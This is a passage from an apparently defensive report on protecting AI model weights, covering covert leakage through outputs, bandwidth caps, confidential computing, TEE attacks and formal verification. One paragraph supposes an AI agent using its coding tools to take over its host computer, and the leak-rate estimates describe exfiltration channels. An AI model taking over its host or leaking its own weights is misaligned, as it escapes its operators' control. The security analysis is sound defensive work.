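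The new method caught a thief who didn't know the seed every time, usually within 6 to 14 answers. A thief who knew the seed could hide data only where two tokens were almost tied, and was much harder to catch. On one model with about 30 billion parameters, the method caught a leak of 0.026 bits per token in every trial, after a median of 85 answers. On another model of similar size, it missed a slightly faster leak in every 250-answer trial. Longer trials might have caught it, but that model's normal errors were frequent enough to hide the leak well.

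The missed leak carried 0.03 bits per token. On a service sending 50 million tokens a second, that would be enough to steal the uncompressed weights of the example model in about two months. The calibration requirement is also a problem because AI companies often change their models and software, and customers change what they ask.

Whether delaying a theft helps depends on the chance of detecting it. Brown and colleagues assume a fixed daily probability of detection, *p*, so a theft that takes *T* days succeeds with probability (1 − *p*)ᵀ. In their example, a thief steals a model of roughly GPT-4's size by hiding its data in text sent to 200,000 accounts. On their assumptions, the theft takes about 6,000 days without compression and 188 days with 32-fold compression. If *p* is 0.1%, compression raises the thief's chance of success from 0.2% to 83%. If *p* is 1%, the chance with compression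 is 15%. Nobody has good evidence for either value, so a company that relies on detection should measure how quickly its staff catch simulated thefts.

Catching a thief doesn't recover the data that has already left, so if the company keeps using the same weights, a second break-in can take the rest of them. The company should count all the data that leaves over the model's life and add up the traffic from every site that holds a copy. A thief who controls ten enclaves, each capped at 1 Mbit/s, can send out 10 Mbit/s in total.

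### Copying a model through its answers

Limits based on the size of the weights don't prevent distillation, which trains a second model to imitate the first one's answers, because the copier never needs the weights. At 1,000 tokens a second, a billion tokens leave in under 12 days, which is as much text as Brown and colleagues used to repair their compressed model. Recomputing the answers to check them doesn't help either, because they are all genuine.

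The main reassurance is that copies distilled from a model's answers typically fall well short of the original, according to Brown and colleagues, who cite several attempts. Exact copying has worked only for very simple models or for small parts of large ones, such as the final layer. This is a good reason to keep guarding the weights, but even a weaker copy of a dangerous model may be dangerous.

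Restricting who gets the model's answers, and how many they get, is still the best defence, and it is much easier inside one company than on a public service. The SL5 draft suggests leaving out the model's intermediate reasoning to save bandwidth, which would probably also make the answers less useful for training.

### Data outside the message

A cap has to count everything a receiver could read, including the packaging around the text. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) estimates that services which send answers one token at a time add about 200 bytes to each token, nearly 100 times what the token itself can carry. If a thief could fill that space with data, the 15 years in the example would fall to about two months. The enclave should therefore send only bare tokens, and a server outside it should add the packaging.

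Limits on outgoing data protect the weights less well when a system produces pictures and video as well as text. In Brown and colleagues' model, if each user also received half an hour of video a day, a thief could steal the uncompressed weights in under four hours. They suggest keeping the language model on separate machines from the systems that produce video, so that only text has to leave the protected servers.

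The timing and order of packets can also carry information. Cankaya, of Oxford's Hardware AI Governance Lab, and four co-authors have designed a gateway to remove such channels, intended for a future treaty under which one country checks that another's data centre isn't secretly sending out the results of forbidden work. The gateway would sit on every external link. It would overwrite the parts of each packet's header that a sender can choose freely, then hold the packets briefly and release them on a fixed schedule. It would also record a cryptographic fingerprint of the contents so that inspectors could later ask for the data and check it.

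Neither country would have to trust the other's processors. The two countries would jointly generate the replacement header values, and each could use simple optical splitters to watch what the other's equipment sends.

Cankaya and colleagues estimated how much data a cheater could still get past the gateway. Faking hardware failures in the middle of answers would leak about 1,000 bits a day. Varying the number of packets in each hundredth of a second could leak about 1,900 bits per second, though further rules would remove most of that. The answers themselves could leak far more. Even with recomputation, they could carry about 0.1 bits per token, so a cluster of 200,000 graphics processors running at full capacity could leak 40 Mbit/s, enough to send a terabyte in under three days.

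Software that makes a model's calculations exactly repeatable could greatly shrink this channel, and Cankaya and colleagues cite recent progress on such software. Their gateway is still only a design. It would not stop data from leaving through radio signals, power lines or a hidden second cable, so it would need the kind of shielding and inspection that the SL5 draft requires.

### Covert-channel limits in older systems

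Designers of older secure systems also quantified leaks. The Orange Book's guidance classed a covert channel's bandwidth as high above 100 bits per second and acceptable in most settings below 1 bit per second. A cap of 1 Mbit/s is 10,000 times the higher figure. The older limits were stricter because the secrets were smaller. At 100 bits per second, the weights in the example would take about 2,500 years to leave, but a 256-bit encryption key would take less than three seconds.

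A cap is easier to evaluate than the older systems, whose evaluators had to search a whole operating system for covert channels and estimate the speed of each one. With a cap, an evaluator can measure the most data the link can carry, including any signal in the timing, and then check that data has no other way out. The device enforcing the cap could be simple enough to examine completely, and it could stay the same while the models behind it change.

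But the result applies only to large secrets, and an encrypted copy of the weights can be unlocked with a small one, the key. If a company sends such a copy out on a disk, as the SL5 draft allows, anyone who obtains the disk needs only the key to read the weights. Even at the Orange Book's 1 bit per second, a 256-bit key would leak in just over four minutes. The company should keep the keys to such disks away from every machine that can send data through the capped link.

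## Confidential computing and tamper-resistant hardware

A company can encrypt its model's weights on disk and in transit, but a processor has to decrypt them to run the model. At that point, anyone who controls the machine can usually read them from its memory. Some methods compute on data that stays encrypted throughout, but Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) describes them as not yet mature enough for AI inference at scale.

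Confidential computing is a more practical approach. The machine decrypts the weights only inside a trusted execution environment (TEE), an area of the processor whose memory the rest of the machine, including the operating system, can't read. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020) reported that TEEs existed only on general-purpose processors, and recommended developing similar features for AI accelerators. NVIDIA has since added them to its H100 and Blackwell accelerators.

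### How confidential inference works

Pattern Labs, a security company that has since renamed itself Irregular, and Anthropic consider three parties: the model's owner, the user, and the service provider whose computers run the model. None of them wants to trust the others with its secrets. In a typical system, a request works like this:

1. As the machine starts, the hardware records a cryptographic fingerprint of each piece of software it loads, up to the program that will run the model. This is called measured boot.
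2. The accelerator starts in its confidential mode and reports its own firmware and settings. The program on the main processor checks the report.
3. The program creates a temporary pair of keys. Anyone can encrypt a message with the public key, but only the program has the private key that decrypts it.
4. The hardware signs an attestation containing the fingerprints and the public key.
5. A key management service, which holds the key to the weights, checks the signature and compares the fingerprints with an approved list. If they match, it encrypts the weights key with the program's public key and sends it over.
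6. The program decrypts the weights inside the TEE and passes them to the accelerator over an encrypted connection.
7. The user's device also checks the attestation, then encrypts the question so that only the program can read it.
8. The accelerator runs the model, and the program encrypts the answer before it leaves the TEE.

The rest of the host computer starts the program, fetches encrypted files and relays messages, but it never holds a usable key. If an attacker swaps the program for one that copies the weights, the fingerprint changes and the service withholds the key.

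### Two separate aims

Suppose a hospital sends patient records to another company's AI model, which runs in a cloud company's data centre. The hospital wants to hide the records from both companies, and the model's owner wants to hide the weights from the hospital and the cloud company. Pattern Labs and Anthropic treat these as independent aims because a system can achieve either without the other. For example, if the cloud company decrypts the records before forwarding them to the trusted execution environment (TEE), it can read them even though the weights remain protected. Similarly, the owner could leave an unencrypted copy of the weights on a training cluster, which would expose the weights but not the records.

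An attestation identifies the program, but the hospital mostly needs to know what the program does with its records, and in particular that it doesn't save or copy them. Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend letting every party read the source code. Each party can then build the program independently and check that the result is identical to the one in use. Without this check, whoever built the running program could have added something that isn't in the source code.

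The model's owner has to worry more about who controls the key. The most convenient choice is the cloud company's key management service, but an attacker who took over the owner's administrator account could edit the service's rules and decrypt a copy of the weights without attacking the TEE. The owner could instead run the service on its own machine, which removes that risk but is difficult to engineer. The safest option is to run the service inside the TEE, so that the key never leaves it. Pattern Labs and Anthropic interpret RAND's 2024 study as effectively requiring this at SL4 and SL5. Some current TEEs make it awkward because they have no permanent storage.

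Even encrypted weights are worth guarding, because a thief can keep the file for years until the key leaks or someone breaks the encryption. Old programs are a risk too. If the owner retires a program because of a security flaw but leaves it on the approved list, an attacker can start the old version, pass attestation and exploit the flaw to get the weights.

The design covers only inference. Most models are trained outside a TEE, so their weights have already existed in unencrypted form. The owner could destroy the unencrypted copies after encrypting the model, or train the model inside a TEE from the start. Training inside a TEE would also keep the weights from the owner's staff, which Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest for models that need SL4 or SL5.

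Encrypting answers all the way to the user also makes it harder for the operator to check them for hidden data. The checking equipment has to read the answers, so it would need its own TEE, which adds to the software that everyone has to trust.

### Systems in use

Amazon, Google and Microsoft all sell confidential computing in their clouds. Customers can check an attestation themselves, but they can't easily check claims about what the provider's staff can do. Amazon had the security firm NCC Group review its claims in 2023. Gekker and colleagues report that Microsoft is working with OpenAI, and Amazon with Anthropic, to bring confidential computing to their AI services. They also warn of a substantial gap between demonstrations and production systems, and note that TEEs from different makers have no common attestation format.

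Apple's Private Cloud Compute, launched in 2024, handles AI requests that are too demanding for an iPhone or Mac. Apple publishes the server software for researchers to inspect, and its devices send requests only to servers that attest to running a published version. Google announced a similar service, Private AI Compute, in 2025. Both are designed to protect users' data and do much less to protect the model's weights, because the same company owns the model, designs the chips and runs the servers.

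On machines with NVIDIA accelerators, a remote user can check two attestations. The main processor's attestation covers the software running in a virtual machine. The accelerator's attestation, on the H100, covers the chip's configuration, including its firmware, built-in start-up code and whether it is in confidential mode, according to *PAL*M* (2026). Neither attestation lets the user inspect the chips' designs. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), an introduction to AMD's TEE for virtual machines, states that the security model requires trust in AMD, including its firmware and microcode.

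The slowdown from confidential computing can be small. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) compared the same workloads with and without confidential mode on one server with eight B200 accelerators.

| Workload | Cost of confidential mode |
|---|---|
| One accelerator, tuned software | Under 1% less output |
| One accelerator, standard software | 35–39% less output |
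| Eight accelerators, 229-billion-parameter model, answers of 2,048 tokens | About 3% less output |
| Same model, answers of 256 tokens | About 14% less output |
| Training on eight accelerators, 16-bit numbers | Steps take 10–13% longer |
| Training on eight accelerators, 8-bit numbers | Steps take 24% longer |

Under confidential computing, calculations run at almost full speed, and most of the delay comes from encrypting traffic between chips. Each command from the main processor to an accelerator takes at least 12 microseconds longer, which adds up when software sends hundreds of commands per token. Bundling commands removes nearly all of this delay. In a simplified test, it reduced the slowdown from a factor of 2.4 to 4%. Traffic between accelerators is harder to reduce, which is why training slows down more.

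Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, which may benefit from low figures, but they describe their method in detail and report bad results as well as good ones. They used only one server and didn't test security. Confidential mode currently blocks the fast route by which network cards write directly to accelerator memory, so a model spread over several servers could lose considerably more speed.

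### Why a TEE is not high assurance

Today's TEEs have a large trusted computing base. Gekker and colleagues count dozens of components in the most advanced systems, and say that a flaw in any one of them can expose the weights. Besides the processor's firmware, the trusted code typically includes everything in the virtual machine that runs the AI model, such as the Linux kernel, accelerator drivers and a machine-learning library like PyTorch. This is far more than the 10,000 or so lines of code for which complete proofs have so far been practical. An operator can remove unnecessary software, but the rest is still much too large to verify.

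Attestation does little to solve this problem. As *AMD SEV-SNP* points out, attestation proves which code the machine loaded but not that the code is correct. An evaluator still needs separate evidence of correctness.

The accelerator's security also depends on the main processor. Thiergart and colleagues note that NVIDIA's Blackwell relies on a TEE in the main processor to isolate its memory and verify code. An attacker who breaks that TEE may therefore be able to reach the weights in the accelerator without finding a flaw in the accelerator.

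An attacker may be able to steal model weights by combining operations that the owner has approved. Running a model involves copying data between different parts of memory. An attacker who controls the host and can choose which addresses to copy may be able to copy some of the weights into the space reserved for the answer. According to Thiergart and colleagues, current commercial accelerators cannot prevent this.

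A TEE also offers some protection against the model itself. An AI agent that uses its coding tools to take over the host computer, like a human intruder, can't simply copy the weights from memory. But a TEE doesn't restrict what the model writes in its answers. It also makes incidents harder to investigate, because makers disable debugging and detailed timing tools to prevent leaks, and staff may be unable to inspect the TEE afterward.

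### Attacks on TEEs

In 2025, researchers disclosed two practical attacks, TEE.fail and Battering RAM, that extract secrets from TEEs in current servers. Both require someone to install a small device inside the machine. The researchers say the equipment costs about $50 for Battering RAM and under $1,000 for TEE.fail. Even the weakest category of attacker on RAND's scale, with a budget of $1,000, could afford the equipment for either attack, although the attacks take far more skill than a hobbyist usually has.

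Intel and AMD replied that their products are not designed to stop physical attacks of this kind. *AMD SEV-SNP* argues that the attacks confirm that the makers were right to exclude them. This is a reasonable reading of the specification, but it does little to reassure customers. In most clouds, one company both owns the hardware and runs the software that manages the virtual machines. Customers can use a TEE to avoid trusting that software, but they still have to trust the company not to tamper with the machine.

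A complete fix will take years to reach data centres. According to *TEE Anchor* (2026), both attacks exploit the way current processors encrypt memory, which a software update can't change. An earlier Intel TEE for consumer PCs resisted this type of attack, so the weakness is avoidable. AMD was able to respond to BadRAM, an earlier attack, with a start-up check whose result appears in the attestation.

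*Proof of Cloud* (2025) cites three further attacks from the same year. WireTap is another physical attack on Intel servers, Heracles targets AMD's TEE for virtual machines, and TDXploit targets Intel's.

*Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes how software alone, without physical access, can extract the root secret behind attestation on AMD's EPYC Milan processors, the first generation with its current TEE. AMD had tied each attestation key to a firmware version, so that a chip with old, flawed firmware couldn't pass as an updated one. Someone with the root secret could still make an insecure machine appear fully updated. The demonstration covers only this older generation, but many such processors are probably still in service.

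*TEE Anchor* notes that machines in closely guarded data centres are harder to attack physically. This is a strong argument for using TEEs inside a company's own secure building, where an attacker would have to recruit or deceive someone with access to the racks. The argument doesn't apply when a company puts its model on a customer's premises, because the customer has all the access and time needed for a physical attack.

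Guards also can't stop an attacker from buying a server of the right type, extracting its attestation key and using it to impersonate a genuine TEE. A key management service that accepted any genuine chip would then send the weights key to the attacker. *TEE Anchor* proposes having an organisation vouch for particular machines, and *Proof of Cloud* aims to show that a virtual machine is running in a real data centre. An owner with its own data centre could more simply record the identity of every chip it installs and release keys only to those chips.

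Pattern Labs and Anthropic summarise RAND's recommendations for SL4 and SL5 as calling for TEEs that protect against physical attack. Current commercial TEEs don't meet that condition by themselves, because their makers exclude such attacks from their threat models.

### Accelerators that don't trust the host

The draft SL5 standard addresses several of these weaknesses by treating the accelerator as a separate secure device that may be plugged into a hostile computer. Thiergart and colleagues require accelerators in weight enclaves to have these features:

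- The maker builds in a unique identity key, which the host can't read. Accelerators use it to prove who they are to remote users and to each other.
- The accelerator decides which parts of its memory the host may access. It cuts off the host before decrypting anything, and encrypts the results before restoring access.
- Hardware encrypts all data that travels between accelerators.
- The accelerator checks signatures on individual operations, such as the program that multiplies two matrices, as well as on its firmware.
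- Tamper protection covers the computing cores and memory, where data is unencrypted, as well as the part that stores the keys.

To stop attackers from combining approved operations, Thiergart and colleagues suggest having the firmware check that operations run in an approved order. Alternatively, a company could merge many operations into a few larger programs and verify that these can't leak data, alone or together. It could do this without the chipmaker's help, but the work may be complicated. Thiergart and colleagues don't know whether either method would be practical for training or interpretability research, or whether suitable accelerators will be available in time.

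Most of these requirements are specific enough for an evaluator to test, but the one on tamper protection isn't. It leaves the choice of mechanisms to each organisation's risk assessment, so two companies could buy very different levels of protection and both comply.

The closest existing design is *Ascend-CC* (Dhar, Thorens et al., 2024), a research system from Huawei and ETH Zurich. It modifies the firmware of a Huawei Ascend 910A accelerator so that the accelerator can protect data without any TEE in the host. The model's owner and the user each agree on a secret key with the accelerator. The owner then sends it the encrypted weights, and the user sends it the encrypted question, both through the untrusted host. When the host instructs it to run the model, the accelerator blocks the host from the relevant memory, confirms that the block is in place, and only then decrypts the weights and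 question. After running the model, it encrypts the answer with the user's key and lets the host collect it.

The accelerator also checks the list of operations before it starts. The model's owner computes a cryptographic code from the correct programs in the correct order. If the host adds, removes or rearranges an operation, the code no longer matches and the accelerator stops. This prevents the host from adding an instruction that copies the weights into the answer.

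Dhar and colleagues found that their protections generally added less than 0.1% to the run time of Llama models with 7 billion to 13 billion parameters. A model with 125 million parameters ran 16% slower on very short inputs, because it finishes so quickly that encryption takes up a noticeable share of the time.

These results come from single accelerators handling one request at a time. A leading model needs many accelerators working together, and the experiments don't cover the links between them. The trusted computing base is smaller than with a TEE in the host, but it isn't small, because the accelerator's control processor runs a cut-down version of Linux. The security analysis is also informal. Dhar and colleagues go too far in arguing that even a cloud company with physical access couldn't compromise the accelerator, because everything that enters or leaves it is encrypted. The weights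 sit unencrypted in the accelerator's memory while the model runs, and the design doesn't cover side channels such as power use, which are easiest to exploit with physical access.

Ascend-CC is still valuable evidence for the SL5 draft because it shows that an existing accelerator can control its own memory and check the order of operations without losing much speed. It provides no evidence about tamper protection, which requires changes to the hardware.

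### The secure weight module

Gekker and colleagues propose going further with a secure weight module, a tamper-resistant device that stores the weights, runs the model inside and lets outsiders do little except query it. The device, which nobody has built, would have no operating system, drivers or general-purpose instructions.

The module would use fixed-function hardware, with circuits that can perform only the operations a language model needs. One part of its memory would hold the weights, which could be loaded only once. A separate part would hold questions, intermediate results and answers. Fixed circuits between the two parts would let the calculation use the weights but never move them into the second part, and a separate monitor would watch for invalid operations. An attacker who took over the host would have no instruction for copying the weights.

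This comes much closer to the reference monitor of the 1970s than a TEE does. The mechanism would be simple enough that engineers might be able to prove its main security properties, which Gekker and colleagues consider impractical for a general-purpose chip with billions of transistors. But if researchers changed how their models work, an old module might be unable to run the new ones. Researchers also couldn't use it to study a model's internal workings, because it is designed to stop anyone from reading them.

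The tamper protection would have to detect an intrusion and erase the secrets before the attacker reached them. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes possible starting points, including memory that wipes itself and packaging that shows whether someone has opened it. Heat makes both harder to apply to AI chips. In one of Asad and Grunseid's training tests, an accelerator drew 960 watts. Removing that heat normally takes metal plates, fans or coolant pipes, each of which complicates a sealed enclosure.

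False alarms would matter too. If each module wiped itself by mistake once in ten years, a data centre with 10,000 modules would have nearly three accidental wipes a day. Staff would get used to reloading weights, and an attacker could hide a real intrusion among the false alarms.

Gekker and colleagues suggest a target of less than 10% performance loss, and they expect the accelerator's design to limit speed more than the security features do. They also cite estimates from leading firms that tamper resistance against states would take 18 months to 4 years to develop. If work began in late 2026, it would finish between spring 2028 and late 2030, so only the shorter estimates fit the SL5 Task Force's goal of 2028 or 2029. These estimates cover only tamper resistance, and Gekker and colleagues think a complete module is probably several years from being ready for production.

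### Why running a model is harder to confine than signing with a key

Like a hardware security module, a secure weight module keeps a secret in a sealed box and handles a few kinds of request. Companies can already buy hardware security modules but not secure weight modules because the two differ in other ways.

A signing key fits on one small chip, but the weights of a trillion-parameter model take up about a terabyte at one byte per parameter. Asad and Grunseid report 183 gigabytes of usable memory on a B200, so the weights alone would need six such modules. The modules would have to exchange intermediate results constantly, and every cable between them would need protection.

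The attackers are also likely to be more capable. Gekker and colleagues note that FIPS 140-3, the usual standard for hardware security modules, wasn't written explicitly with state attackers in mind. They want new specifications that also cover attacks using power measurements and electromagnetic signals.

The hardest difference to overcome between signing keys and AI models is how much their outputs reveal. Decades of cryptographic research support the claim that an attacker can collect millions of signatures from a well-designed scheme and still have no practical way to work out the key. Nobody has comparable evidence for AI models, and a complete guarantee may be impossible, because an answer is useful only if it conveys some of what the model has learned. Even a perfectly sealed module is therefore open to distillation, in which an attacker trains another model on its answers.

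Gekker and colleagues suggest several ways to slow this down. The module could return only the most likely tokens instead of the full list of probabilities, keep the model's reasoning private, add a little random noise, and watch for suspicious patterns of questions. Each measure makes the model less useful or risks blocking honest customers. None has a proven limit on how much an attacker can learn, and Gekker and colleagues call this an open problem that must be solved before the module can deliver its full benefits.

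## Formal verification of the software and hardware around a model

Several designs in earlier sections depend on one small part doing exactly what it should, such as a gateway that caps outgoing data or a kernel that keeps programs apart. Formal verification can provide very strong evidence that such a part does so. Someone writes a mathematical specification of what the part must do, and a computer checks a proof that the design or program meets it.

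People who call an AI system "formally verified" may mean that some of its code meets a specification, that the weights can't leave, or that the model behaves well. Engineers can already prove that small components meet their specifications, and can prove some of what is needed to show that the weights can't leave. They have no way to prove that a leading model behaves well.

### What a proof can cover

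The seL4 kernel is the best-known example of verified code. In slides promoting formal methods, the research institute SRI International (2025) lists processors, separation kernels and cryptographic libraries among the things that engineers now verify "almost routinely". "Routinely" is somewhat overstated. Apple has verified a cryptographic library, for example, but Inc. Russia reports that the company has to update it cautiously because the checks take so long.

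Keeping the weights in is a property of a whole site, though an engineer can state part of it exactly. Suppose a gateway must keep outgoing data to an average of *r* bits per second, while allowing short bursts of up to *b* bits. If *S*(*t*) is the total number of bits sent by time *t*, the specification is:

*S*(*t*) − *S*(*s*) ≤ *r*(*t* − *s*) + *b*, for all times *s* ≤ *t*

The gateway can enforce this by tracking one number, its credit, which grows at *r* per second up to a maximum of *b*. The gateway sends a packet only if its credit is at least the packet's size, and then deducts that size from the credit. The proof is that the gateway has at most *b* in credit at time *s* and gains at most *r*(*t* − *s*) more by time *t*. Its credit never falls below zero, so it can't send more than *b* + *r*(*t* − *s*) in that interval.

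The result holds whatever the packets contain, but it assumes that the clock is right, nobody has replaced the program, all outgoing data passes through the gateway, and *S* counts everything a receiver could observe, including packet timing. It also does not cover restarts. If the gateway starts with full credit each time, anyone who can restart it gets another *b* bits per restart.

Proof can't remove most of these assumptions. Someone still has to look for hidden cables, measure radio emissions and watch the couriers. The proof can establish at most that the weights can't leave through this gateway faster than the cap allows.

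The experts who ranked priorities for Gekker and colleagues placed formal verification of security properties ninth in importance. Gekker and colleagues describe its aim as preventing "specific dangerous or unaligned AI actions", such as unauthorised copying of data out of the system. Such copying is better suited to proof than most dangerous actions because an engineer can define it exactly.

Researchers can prove some things about the behaviour of small neural networks. Cofer (2023) describes tests of a network that steers an aircraft away from others. A verification tool confirmed that the aircraft always turned away from an intruder flying in the same direction less than 2,750 metres away. It also found that the aircraft did not turn away from an oncoming intruder at the minimum distance. Both checks were possible because the network's inputs were a few measurements and "turns away" has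 an exact meaning.

Large language models are vastly bigger, and honest advice is much harder to define than a turn. Galois, a company that specialises in formal verification, concedes in *Formal methods + AI* that the vast majority of machine-learning models don't lend themselves to it. Studying a model's internal workings can't yet take its place. According to Help Net Security's *Proving what a military AI model will do is the real problem* (2026), that research hasn't produced findings the whole field accepts.

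Guardrails may also be limited in principle. In June 2026, NIST announced a proof by one of its scientists, Apostol Vassilev, that no finite set of guardrails can resist every hostile prompt. Vassilev adapted the logic Kurt Gödel used in 1931 to show that no finite list of axioms can settle every question in mathematics. The proof doesn't show how hard the remaining prompts are to find, and Vassilev thinks developers can make attacks difficult. The proof is still a good reason not to base a high-assurance policy on guardrails. It doesn't undermine the gateway, because the gateway counts bits and doesn't have to interpret them.

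### Which components suit proof

A component is well suited to formal verification if it is small, has a short specification and rarely changes. The table applies these criteria to the main parts of an AI system.

| Component | A useful thing to prove | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Protocols and cryptographic code | Only the intended computer can learn the key | Leaks through timing and power use |
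| Gateways | Outgoing data stays under a cap and in an approved format | Other routes out of the site |
| Hypervisors, which run virtual machines | One virtual machine can't read another's memory | The behaviour of processors and attached devices |
| Compilers | The compiled program does what the source code says | AI compilers rearrange arithmetic, which changes rounding |
| Drivers and accelerator firmware | The host never gets access to protected memory | Large, often secret, and different for each chip |
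| Training code | The program reads only approved files and doesn't corrupt memory | Constant change, and no specification of a "good" model |

Protocols and gateways are the best candidates for formal verification, and RAND's design for a secure inference data centre already calls for verified protocols between its partitions. Hypervisors are the next best candidates. *Developing provably correct Rust code with Verus* (Parno, 2026) reports that Amazon has proved the correctness of key components of its Nitro Isolation Engine, which keeps customers' virtual machines apart. Verus is an open-source tool that checks Rust programs against a specification.

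Amazon's work is the best sign so far that verified isolation is practical in a commercial cloud, despite frequent updates and demanding customers. But the verification covers only "key components" of the engine, and isolating virtual machines on the main processor doesn't protect weights in an accelerator. Verus also checks source code, so its results depend on the Rust compiler, in which Anthropic's researchers found a previously unknown bug in 2026.

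Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (2026) reports a more worrying flaw in Caliptra, an open design for the part of a chip that checks firmware before running it. The flaw was in the process for updating firmware and could have let a chip run unverified firmware. If this part of the chip fails, attestation and signature checks provide little assurance. Its job is also narrow enough for an engineer to specify, so it ought to be among the first components to verify formally.

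Training code should be among the last components to verify. A company can keep the weights from leaking without verifying it, provided verified components surround it and control everything that leaves. Drivers are harder to leave unverified, because many of them can read the memory that holds the weights. The accelerators specified in the draft SL5 standard would help by protecting their memory from the host and its drivers.

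Components outside the verified core can still benefit from less demanding checks. *Provable Security* (Shull, 2026) describes five levels that the US Department of War is considering for its own software. The first is an automatically extracted description of the system's architecture. The next three add, in turn, descriptions of the valid inputs at every interface, a certificate of memory safety, and proofs of chosen properties. The top level requires full functional correctness and proofs of security against a defined threat model. An AI company might aim for the top level for its gateway and only memory safety for its training code.

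### The HighVoltage trial

HighVoltage is testing whether AI can make proofs about ordinary, widely used code much cheaper. RAND conceived and funded the trial, and Galois and an AI company called Math, Inc. are carrying it out. The target is about 1,200 lines of C in the Linux version of WireGuard, a program that encrypts traffic between computers. These lines handle the handshake, in which two computers confirm each other's identity and agree on temporary keys.

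Researchers had already verified much of what surrounds this code. WireGuard's *Formal Verification* lists several proofs of the protocol's design, including one that anyone can rerun with a free tool. Another proof covers only a variant of WireGuard, because the real handshake ends with a message that belongs to the next stage of the protocol, which didn't fit the researchers' mathematical model. They consider the variant equivalent in substance, which is probably right, but they don't prove it.

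In 2018, WireGuard's developers also began replacing its cryptographic code with verified versions. WireGuard's *Formally Verified Cryptographic Primitive Implementations* reports that the new code was faster. On one Intel laptop processor, the 64-bit version took 109,783 cycles per call, down from 121,794, and the 32-bit version took 232,710, down from 411,588. Verified code doesn't have to be slower, and a proof can give developers the confidence to use optimisations that would otherwise look risky.

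HighVoltage addresses the C code that connects the protocol to the cryptography. Even if both are sound, this code could still copy a key into a buffer too small for it.

Galois' *High Voltage* describes a project that aims to cut the time needed for a proof from years of expert work to days or weeks. Galois is using AI models with VST, a mature set of tools for proving properties of C programs in the Rocq proof checker. Math, Inc. is attempting the same task in Lean, another proof checker, whose tools for real-world code are less developed, and hopes to improve those tools in the process.

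The best outcome would be a machine-checked proof that the handshake code follows the protocol's specification and is memory safe. Galois would also count the project as a success if the teams failed but documented exactly where the tools, the methods or the AI fell short. That standard is reasonable for research, but it means the project can hardly fail. Only a finished proof would be evidence that AI can verify deployed code at commercial speed, and readers would also need to know how many hours of expert help the proof took. Galois's account of the project does not include a result.

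Even a finished proof would have gaps. A VST proof applies to C as a particular verified compiler treats it, but Linux distributors normally use other compilers. The handshake code also calls unverified parts of the Linux kernel to manage memory, locks and timers, and the proof would have to assume that those parts work.

### From 1,200 lines to a million

The seL4 project gives a rough idea of how much work such proofs would take without AI. Its kernel-specific proofs took 11 person-years for 7,500 lines of C, or about 680 lines per person-year. The simplest extrapolation keeps that rate constant. A second uses Heiser's square rule for effort and assumes that the specification grows in proportion to the code.

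| Size of program | Constant rate per line | Square rule |
|---|---|---|
| 1,200 lines | 1.8 person-years | 0.3 person-years |
| 7,500 lines (seL4) | 11 person-years | 11 person-years |
| 1 million lines | 1,500 person-years | 196,000 person-years |

These figures are crude because they come from a single project, they leave out the nine person-years that went into reusable tools, and kernel code differs from a cryptographic handshake. They still give a rough sense of how much AI has to change.

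To verify 1,200 lines in two person-weeks, AI would have to reduce the labor required by a factor of about 46 at the constant rate, or 7 under the square rule. For a team of 30 people to verify a million lines in two years, the factor would have to be 24 at the constant rate, but more than 3,000 under the square rule. Success at HighVoltage would therefore be encouraging for small components, but it would not show that the same methods can work for an operating system.

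The square rule applies when every part of a program can affect every other part. If engineers divided a million lines into 133 parts the size of seL4, with narrow interfaces between them, the cost might stay close to the constant rate. AI could help most by reorganising old software in this way, since few large programs are already divided so cleanly. It would also have to repair proofs quickly when the code changes. The seL4 team once needed a person-year for a small change, which is far too slow for a team that releases software every week.

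### What AI-written proofs have achieved

The most substantial result so far comes from Anthropic and Theorem, a verification company. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes proofs about 123 open-source libraries, many times more software than a human team could normally attempt. All the libraries belong to OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that looks for bugs by feeding programs many random or altered inputs.

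Claude, Anthropic's model, turned the existing tests into specifications. Each test runs a library from one of 239 entry points. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs show that for any input under 64 megabytes, the program exits normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. Ordinary testing can try only a tiny fraction of those inputs.

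Claude then wrote proofs about the compiled code, and Rocq checked them. Because the proofs are about compiled code, a bug in the compiler can't invalidate the result. When Claude found a bug in a library, it corrected the code and wrote a proof for the new version. РБК-Украина's *Скрытые ошибки в ПО*, a Ukrainian news report on the work, mentions a bug in an image decoder that years of testing had missed. The bug appears only with about 64 megabytes of input and more than 2 gigabytes of memory.

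*Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026) puts the total length of the proofs at 180 million lines, while *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* (Keles, 2026) puts it at a billion. Even the lower figure averages about 750,000 lines per entry point, nearly four times the length of the original seL4 proof.

These proofs guarantee much less than seL4's, since a library that never crashes may still produce the wrong answer. They also cover only programs that do one thing at a time, on a mathematical model of Linux and of RISC-V, an open processor design that few data-centre servers use. On the War Department's scale, they reach roughly the middle level, memory safety, for a restricted kind of program. The change in cost is still remarkable, and memory errors are among the most common ways for attackers to break into software.

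AI has also made deeper proofs cheaper in at least one case. Inc. Russia reports that a tool built by Chuyue Sun and colleagues completed a verification project on the Signal messaging app's protocol in half a day, for less than $500. Similar work had taken three specialists five months. Sun has since joined &Truth, a start-up that sells automated verification and has raised $70 million, so the comparison is worth confirming independently. Another such company, Harmonic, has raised $295 million. Its tool handles hardware designs as well as C, and chipmakers including Nvidia are testing it.

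An attempt at a proof can be worthwhile even if nobody finishes the proof. In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) describe how Boris Cherny of Anthropic used a couple of short prompts to have a model translate one of the company's software kits into Lean, which led to 16 sets of corrections. Tolmach and Klaus, whose employer sells verification, welcome the result but point out that finding bugs doesn't show that the remaining code is correct.

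### Wrong specifications

A proof shows only that a program meets its specification, so someone has to write down how the program should behave before an AI can prove that it does. Most software has never had a specification. Metz notes in *Cyber Defence* that this makes software harder for AI than mathematics, where the rules have been settled for centuries.

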